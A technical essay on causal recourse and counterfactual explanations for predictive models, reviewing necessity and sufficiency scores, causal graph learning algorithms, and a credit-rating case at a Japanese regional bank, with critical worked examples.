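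The two suggestions to lower x7 would not work even as ways to game the model. Lowering x7 to 47.2 with x3 fixed raises the predicted result from 64.1 to 67.2, which is a pass. But x3 depends on x7, so it would fall by 5 points and return the prediction to 64.1. x7 has the same role here as breakfast in the blood test example.

This second kind of failure can occur without a collider. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so earning 0.5 more looks sufficient. But if people spend half of any extra income, the applicant needs to earn 1 more. If they spend all of it, no rise in income is enough.

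### Larger tests

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) reports the kind of simulation Smith recommends, with 200 people in each of 10 runs. It compares ordinary counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change that reverses the model's decision, with ICR, which finds the action that takes the least effort and is likely to improve the target. The table shows ICR with a required success probability of 95%.

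| Simulated setting | Ordinary: model accepts | Ordinary: target improves | ICR: target improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes of the target | 100% | 41% | 95% |
| Three features, one an effect of the target | 98% | 17% | 96% |
| Programming skill | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Covid screening | 100% | 0% | 95% |

In the programming example, experience and a degree raise a person's skill, and skill affects their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The ordinary explanations recommended only improving the GitHub profile, which reversed the decision for everyone but made nobody a better programmer. The researchers' own suggestions, which aimed at real improvement, took about eight times as much effort in this setting by their measure.

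The 41% in the first row needs a different explanation, because every feature there is a cause of the target. An ordinary counterfactual explanation stops once the predicted chance of a good outcome reaches 50%, so we should expect about half of the people who follow it to fall short. Requiring a higher probability solves this problem, but it doesn't help when a suggestion changes an effect of the target.

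Smith infers the noise terms from the student's actual result, but a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In their simulations, König and colleagues therefore draw a possible outcome using the model's probability, infer the noise terms that fit it, and repeat this many times.

All these tests assume that the analyst knows the graph. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, start from a set of graphs that fit the data equally well and look for one action that reverses the model's decision under all of them. In a simulation with 20 variables, they found such an action for 341 of 1,000 people, and it worked for 251 of them under the true equations. When they required success under only some of the graphs, they could advise 436 people, but the advice worked for 184, so the success rate fell from 74% to 42%. They checked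 whether the model's decision changed, not whether the target did, so some of the successes could be gaming.

### The second attempt

Pearl's three steps keep the student's noise terms the same, so they show what would have happened on the first attempt. But a student who follows the advice has to take the exam again. Plečko and colleagues point out that ability will probably be much the same two weeks later, but sleep and stress may not be. A pass by 0.01 could then easily become a fail. They propose using records of the same people before and after they act to estimate how much carries over.

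The model may change between attempts too. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) simulated 5,000 rejected applicants in each of five artificial settings, and 1,000 in a sixth based on college grades. After the applicants followed their advice, the researchers retrained the model on data that included them. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactual explanations fell by 81 percentage points. In the artificial settings it fell by between 1 and 98 points. For people advised to change causes of the target, it didn't fall in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the size of the drop is little guide to how often this happens in practice.

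The drop occurs because the model relied on an association between busy GitHub profiles and skill, which gaming destroys. Once unskilled applicants also have busy profiles, a retrained model gives profile activity less weight.

Acting on a cause is usually safer, but König and colleagues construct a case where it also fails. Applicants have an unrecorded level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. They are qualified if it exceeds 0.55, or 0.45 if they have a degree. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified. The model rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they then earn degrees, only those above 0.45 become qualified, so 18% of them do (0.10/0.55). Among the original degree holders, 55% were qualified. The new degree holders look identical to the original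 ones, and if they supply a fifth of the data for retraining, the new model rejects everyone with a degree.

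## Credit ratings: scores when the graph is assumed or learned from data

Smith could check every suggested change against the equations that produced the students' grades. A bank explaining its credit ratings has no such equations, so it has to assume a causal graph, usually based on earlier research or its staff's judgement, or learn one from its records.

### An assumed graph for German credit data

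Galhotra and colleagues assumed a causal graph from an earlier paper on fairness for the German credit data. The data describe 1,000 bank customers by 20 attributes and class them as good or bad risks. To test LEWIS against known answers, they also used this graph to generate 10,000 artificial customers with six attributes, and trained a random forest to predict a credit score between 0 and 1. They calculated the true counterfactual scores from the equations that generated the data. LEWIS's estimates were close to the true scores, including those for age and sex, which SHAP had scored near zero.

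LEWIS received the same graph that had generated the data, so the test shows that its formulas work when the graph is right. Galhotra and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to slight violations of its assumptions, but the only assumption they deliberately violated was monotonicity. They changed the equations so that a higher age sometimes lowered the credit score, and measured the violation as

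P( O(x) = o' | X = x', O = o )

This is the share of people with the lower value and a positive decision who would get a negative decision with the higher value. The error in LEWIS's scores stayed below 5% as long as this share was below 0.25, and the ranking of the features didn't change.

Other lenders may not get such small errors. If nothing confounds the feature, the monotone formula understates NESUF for a pair of values by

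violation × P(o|x')

With a violation of 0.25 and an approval rate of 50% at the lower value, the error is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For the same violation, the error is below 0.05 only if the approval rate is below 20%. SUF is more sensitive because its error is this product divided by P(o'|x'), which is 0.25 here. Violations can also be larger, as with the exclusive-or coins, where the violation is 1.

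On the real German data, account status and credit history had sufficiency scores close to 1 but low necessity scores. Galhotra and colleagues find this reasonable because good credit history helps a refused applicant a great deal, while an approved applicant usually has several points in their favour and can lose one and still be approved. They also found that improving account status was more likely to reverse a refusal for older applicants, who tend to have a better credit history. Nobody knows the true scores for these customers, so the researchers could only compare their results with intuition and earlier studies.

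Results for US census data show how much the scores depend on the assumed arrows. A neural network's predictions differed from a random forest's on more than 20% of the test cases, and the network relied heavily on a person's class of employment. The graph had arrows from sex and native country to employment class, so these two features also ranked high. If either arrow represented only an association, that feature's score would include an effect that doesn't exist.

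### One refusal with two possible causes

Even with the right graph, a counterfactual score may not identify the reason for a decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* illustrates this with the fictional Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. It refuses Alice, a woman with bad credit. The bank would still have refused her if she had good credit, because it doesn't check women's credit, or if she were a man, because she would have failed the check. NEC, SUF and NESUF are all zero for Alice's gender and for her credit, even though the bank refused her because she is a woman. Changing both features together would have got her the loan, so the pair has a SUF of 1, but this doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

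In a second version of the example, chance plays a part. The bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and refuses everyone it doesn't check. It approves 90% of the women who pass the check and 5% of the men who fail it. Alice's scores are now:

SUF for good credit = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

SUF for being a man = 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

Alice's NESUF values are the same, because a woman with bad credit never gets a loan. The score for credit is four times the score for gender, although the bank never looked at Alice's credit. The paper concludes that these scores cannot show which causal path was active.

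That conclusion is too strong for this version, because the calculation leaves out the known fact that the bank didn't check Alice. If the context k includes this fact, her score for credit falls to zero, since better credit would not have led to a check. Her score for gender stays at about 0.045, so gender now correctly ranks above credit. But the gender score is still very low, and in the first version it remains zero whatever the context includes.

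The paper's own method, probabilistic causal impact, holds some variables at their actual values while it changes a feature. In the first version, Alice had not failed a credit check. If she had been a man and this had stayed true, the bank would have approved her, so the method attributes the rejection to gender. The method averages over many choices of which variables to hold fixed, using weights the analyst chooses. It needs a complete probabilistic model of the situation as well as a graph. In the paper's tests, an exact search for such causes ran out of time at 17 variables, whereas the new method identified 85% of causes correctly with 89 variables.

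The two approaches answer different questions. Alice's low score for gender is correct if she wants to know whether a man with her credit would have got the loan, but it would mislead a court that wanted to know whether the bank refused her because of her gender.

### Graphs that no amount of data can distinguish

Galhotra and colleagues say that an analyst can check an assumed graph against historical data. This is true of some arrows but not all of them. Data test a graph through the independences it implies, and different graphs can imply the same ones. For three variables linked in a row, X – Z – Y, there are four possibilities:

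| Graph | X and Y in the whole population | X and Y among cases with the same Z |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: X → Z → Y | Associated | Independent |
| Reversed chain: Y → Z → X | Associated | Independent |
| Fork: Z → X, Z → Y | Associated | Independent |
| Collider: X → Z, Y → Z | Independent | Associated |

The data can identify the collider but can't distinguish the other three graphs from one another, however many cases there are. Those three graphs form a Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs belong to the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked.

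Background knowledge can narrow the class. If Y is a model's prediction, it causes nothing, which rules out the reversed chain. The chain and the fork remain. These are the graphs of the bike firm, where X had a NESUF of 0.6, and the hotel, where it had a NESUF of 0. In this case, we can't tell from the data whether a feature has a large effect on the model's decisions or none.

The number of graphs in a class depends on how the variables are linked. A tree of 20 variables without colliders has 20 possible graphs, one for each variable that could be the root. When every pair of variables is linked, any causal order fits, so four variables have 24 possible graphs and seven have 5,040.

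### What the learning algorithms assume

An algorithm that learns a causal graph from data can choose between equivalent graphs only by making further assumptions. Takahashi and colleagues tested several algorithms, including PC, DirectLiNGAM and NOTEARS. All three assume that no hidden variable affects two or more recorded variables and that the graph has no loops.

PC relies on the fewest assumptions beyond the independences in the data. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link when the two are independent, either overall or among cases that share the values of other variables. It then finds the colliders and directs any other link that would create a new collider or a loop if it pointed the other way. The remaining links stay undirected. PC assumes faithfulness, so it can produce the wrong graph when paths cancel out or when variables are related by exclusive-or.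 Takahashi and colleagues used a version that tests for independence with partial correlations, which works best when the relationships are linear.

DirectLiNGAM assumes that every relationship is linear and that the random errors are not normally distributed. Suppose Y = X + E, where X and E are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If we predict Y from X, the prediction errors have the same spread for every X. If we predict X from Y, the best guess is Y/2, and the spread of the errors depends on Y. When Y is 0.1, X must lie between 0 and 0.1, so the guess is off by at most 0.05. When Y is 1, X can be anything from 0 to 1, so the guess can be off by as much as 0.5. This asymmetry shows that X causes Y. It would disappear if X and E were normally distributed, because the spread of the errors would then be constant in both directions.

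NOTEARS looks for the set of weights that best predicts every variable from the others, subject to the condition that the arrows form no loop. For d variables with a matrix of weights W, the condition is

h(W) = trace( exp(W ∘ W) ) − d = 0

where W ∘ W contains the squared weights. The trace adds up the strengths of all loops in the graph, so h is zero only if there are none. This turns the search into a problem that standard optimisation software can handle.

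According to Takahashi and colleagues, NOTEARS assumes that all the random errors have the same variance. This matters because the method compares total squared errors, which depend on the units. Let X and E have a variance of 1 and let Y = X + E, so Y has a variance of 2. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1 = 2 with the arrow X → Y and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 with Y → X, so the method correctly selects X → Y. But if Y is recorded in units ten times as large, its variance falls to 0.02. The totals become 1.01 for X → Y and 0.52 for Y → X, and the method selects the wrong direction, so a bank could reverse an arrow by recording sales in millions of yen instead of thousands.

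### Seven features and a target

Takahashi and colleagues tested whether a learned graph leads to better scores. They generated data from a graph with seven features and a target, using the same sample size, number of bins and type of model as in their three-variable simulation. They learned a graph with each algorithm, estimated the largest NESUF of every feature under that graph, and compared it with the true value.

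The experiments used three levels of background knowledge for the algorithms: none, the constraint that the target causes nothing, and the assumption that every feature directly causes the target. The third level leaves only the links between features to learn. The table gives the average error for the linear data, with the correlation between the estimated and true rankings in brackets.

| Algorithm and background knowledge | Uniform errors | Normal errors |
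|---|---|---|
| DirectLiNGAM, none | 0.003 (0.99) | 0.361 (0.33) |
| DirectLiNGAM, target causes nothing | 0.003 (0.99) | 0.285 (0.74) |
| DirectLiNGAM, every feature causes the target | 0.170 (0.61) | 0.191 (0.59) |
| PC, none | 0.063 to 0.095 (0.90 to 0.85) | 0.098 to 0.119 (0.88 to 0.85) |
| PC, target causes nothing | 0.009 to 0.070 (0.98 to 0.91) | 0.009 to 0.101 (0.98 to 0.90) |
| PC, every feature causes the target | 0.171 (0.61) | 0.191 (0.56) |
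| NOTEARS, none | 0.171 (0.61) | 0.416 (0.67) |
| NOTEARS, every feature causes the target | 0.171 (0.61) | 0.191 (0.56) |
| No graph | 0.171 (0.61) | 0.191 (0.56) |

When the noise was uniformly distributed, which suits DirectLiNGAM, using the learned graph almost eliminated the error. The spread between runs suggests that the algorithm found a correct graph nearly every time. About three failures in 100 runs, each with an error of about 0.12, would produce the reported average and spread.

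With normally distributed errors, DirectLiNGAM nearly doubled the error, from 0.191 without a graph to 0.361. These figures contradict Takahashi and colleagues' statement that the learned graphs did better than no graph in all the linear cases. The bike firm example shows how a wrong graph can do worse than none. The no-graph estimate for the season is correct, but an algorithm that reversed the arrow between season and temperature would adjust for temperature and give the season a score of 0. The no-graph estimate is wrong only where there is confounding, while a reversed arrow can also remove a real effect.

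Without background knowledge, NOTEARS did no better than having no graph when the errors were uniform, and its scores were the least accurate of any method when the errors were normal. The paper nevertheless describes it as consistently accurate with both kinds of error. With normal errors, NOTEARS ranked the features somewhat better than the no-graph estimate did, with a correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.56. DirectLiNGAM showed the same pattern when it was given the background knowledge that the target causes nothing, so a poor graph can make the scores less accurate but still improve their order.

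PC was the safest choice because it did better than the no-graph estimate in both columns, except under the assumption that every feature causes the target. The table gives ranges because PC left some edges undirected. Takahashi and colleagues tried the possible directions and reported the graphs whose rankings agreed best and worst with the true ranking. With normally distributed errors and a target that causes nothing, the error was 0.009 for the best graph and 0.101 for the worst. A bank can't pick the best graph this way, because it would need to know the true scores.

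The comparison probably measures only the error that comes from the graph. An average error of 0.003 is very small for a score that is the largest of 45 estimates, so the "true" values were probably estimated with the correct graph rather than calculated from the equations. If so, the comparison would not show problems that affect every estimate, such as the missing combinations in the three-variable simulation.

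### Why one setting made almost no difference

Assuming that every feature directly causes the target gave nearly the same results as having no graph, whichever algorithm was used. This is surprising because a model's prediction depends directly on every input the model uses, so the assumption describes the prediction well even if some features have no effect on the target. An algorithm that found the correct links between the features should therefore have produced correct scores.

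Takahashi and colleagues explain that the calculation uses the no-graph estimate when no set of variables meets the backdoor criterion. But without hidden variables, such a set always exists, because adjusting for a feature's direct causes blocks every backdoor path. The near-identical results suggest that the software used the no-graph estimate far more often than it should have.

This setting had more of an advantage in other tests. The tests with a mix of yes-or-no and continuous features used LiM, a relative of DirectLiNGAM. With uniform error terms, the setting reduced the error from 0.174 to 0.138, and LiM without background knowledge reduced it to 0.123. With normal error terms, which violate LiM's assumptions, the setting made almost no difference (0.154 instead of 0.155), and LiM without background knowledge did worse (0.173) than using no graph.

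In the nonlinear tests, score errors without a graph were small, at 0.034 with uniform error terms and 0.037 with normal ones. PC, constrained so that the target causes nothing, reduced the first to 0.018. With normal error terms, it reduced the score error only to 0.033 and made the ranking worse, with the correlation falling from 0.33 to 0.18. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that monotonicity may have failed in the nonlinear data. Another possible reason is that some true scores were so close together that even small errors changed their order. Takahashi and colleagues recommend trying several algorithms, since the wrong one can give worse results than using no graph.

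### Credit ratings at Shiga Bank

The researchers then applied their method to 14,018 business customers of Shiga Bank, a regional bank in Japan. They grouped the bank's credit grades into high and low and trained a random forest to predict them from five features: industry type, capital stock, number of employees, annual sales, and total liabilities and equity. They divided each of the four numerical features into ten bins with equal numbers of firms. They don't report how accurate the model was.

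The researchers assumed that industry type affects the other four features and that nothing affects industry type. They used DirectLiNGAM to learn the remaining links. In the resulting graph, capital stock affects "total liabilities and equity", and both affect sales. Neither sales nor the number of employees affects any other feature.

Industry type had the highest NESUF, and capital stock also scored high. Both scores fell without the graph, especially the one for capital stock. Takahashi and colleagues say the lower scores contradict what is known about lending, since a firm with more capital can do more business, which should improve its rating.

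The result for industry type doesn't fit the theory. Nothing in the graph affects industry type, so no adjustment is needed and P(o|do(x)) = P(o|x). Its score should therefore be the same with and without the graph. The gap between the two scores must come from the way the software estimated them, and the same may be true of part of the gap for capital stock.

Second, the explanation for capital stock doesn't account for the difference. The no-graph estimate counts the whole association between capital stock and the rating, including any effect through sales. Industry type is the only cause of capital stock in this graph, and adjusting for it would raise the score only if firms in capital-intensive industries tended to get lower ratings for other reasons. That is possible, but the researchers don't say whether they checked.

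The description of the bank analysis by Takahashi and colleagues makes clear that it assumes every feature directly causes the rating, but the paper labels this setting inconsistently. In the February 2024 version, setting (a) means that the target causes nothing and setting (b) means that every feature directly causes the target. The April 2024 version swaps these labels in the simulations but not in the section on the bank, which still says (b). Assuming that every feature directly causes the target made almost no difference in the linear simulations with continuous features.

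The only check on the learned graph was whether its arrows seemed plausible. The arrow from capital stock to total liabilities and equity is safe, since capital stock is part of that total. The arrow from total liabilities and equity to sales is less certain. Assets help a firm sell more, but sales also bring in profits that add to equity, so the reverse arrow would be just as plausible. If every pair of the four numerical features stays associated whichever other features are held fixed, independence tests alone would allow all 24 causal orders. The choice between them would then depend on DirectLiNGAM's assumptions of linearity and independent, non-normal errors.

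Binning makes those assumptions less plausible. If the equation predicts the top sales bin for a firm in the top capital stock bin, the error can only be zero or negative, because there is no higher sales bin. For a firm in the middle, the error can be positive or negative. The errors therefore depend on capital stock, but DirectLiNGAM assumes they are independent of the cause. Missing combinations are also a problem, because scoring sales under this graph means comparing firms with the same industry, capital stock, and total liabilities and equity, and few firms with very little capital have very high sales.

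The paper also reports NEC and SUF for the bank's customers, and SUF was high for most features. If the researchers used the shortened formulas printed in the paper, confounding could distort these scores for every feature except industry type. The overall SUF is the score for the most favourable pair of bins, so a value close to 1 doesn't mean that a modest increase in capital would usually improve a low rating.

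### Working with several possible graphs

An analyst can calculate a score under every graph that fits the data and report the range, instead of choosing one graph. For the table shared by the bike firm and the hotel, this gives a NESUF between 0 and 0.6 for X, which the model ignores, and exactly 1 for Z.

Li and colleagues use the same idea to advise people whom a model has refused. In their mortgage example, the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The smallest change that works under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt is a slightly larger change, but it works under both graphs because neither value depends on the arrow's direction once both are set directly.

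Sometimes no change works under every graph. Suppose the only feature an applicant can change is X, the model uses only Z, and the direction of the arrow between them is unknown. If Z causes X, changing X achieves nothing. Li and colleagues constructed an example with 20 variables and 20 possible graphs, in which 100 people could all get advice when the researchers considered up to 15 of the graphs. With all 20, they could advise everyone only by accepting advice that worked under 60% of the graphs. When they required 80%, they could advise 95 people, and at 90% only 38. They chose the model and the order of the graphs to show this problem, so the numbers don't measure how common it is.

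The percentages can mislead because they give every graph equal weight. In a star-shaped graph like the one Li and colleagues use, one central variable is linked to each of the other 19. Only one of the 20 possible graphs has an arrow from a given outer variable to the centre, so that arrow gets a weight of 5%. With only two variables, the same arrow would get 50%. Adding irrelevant variables therefore makes the arrow look less likely, without any new evidence about its direction. Li and colleagues let the analyst set other weights based on knowledge of the subject.

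Most methods still depend on a single graph. *Causal SHAP* uses the graph learned by PC to simulate features, predicting each one from its causes with a linear regression. It then rescales the values to add up to the prediction, so the total will match the prediction even if some of the arrows are wrong. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that a valid graph is hard to obtain and often takes expert knowledge. Witter and colleagues suggest studying how errors in the graph affect do-Shapley values, and Avasarala and colleagues leave uncertainty about the graph to future research.

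Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) avoid the graph altogether in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, which studies models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. Their data came from a collection of more than 200 drilled sites that experts had graded on seismic signs. They argue that LEWIS is of limited use for such data because a causal graph is hard to obtain. Their necessity score changes one feature in a record and counts how often the model's output changes. Their sufficiency score takes cases whose output is the opposite of a reference case's, gives them the reference case's value for the feature, and counts how often their output switches to match.

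Both scores assume that changing one feature leaves the others as they are, which amounts to a graph with no arrows between the features. Part of this assumption is testable from data, unlike the direction of a single arrow, because features with neither arrows between them nor common causes should be independent. If the features are correlated only through common causes, the scores can still be right about the effect of a change. If some features affect others, the scores describe the effect of editing a record. They would, for example, give the season at the bike firm a score of zero.
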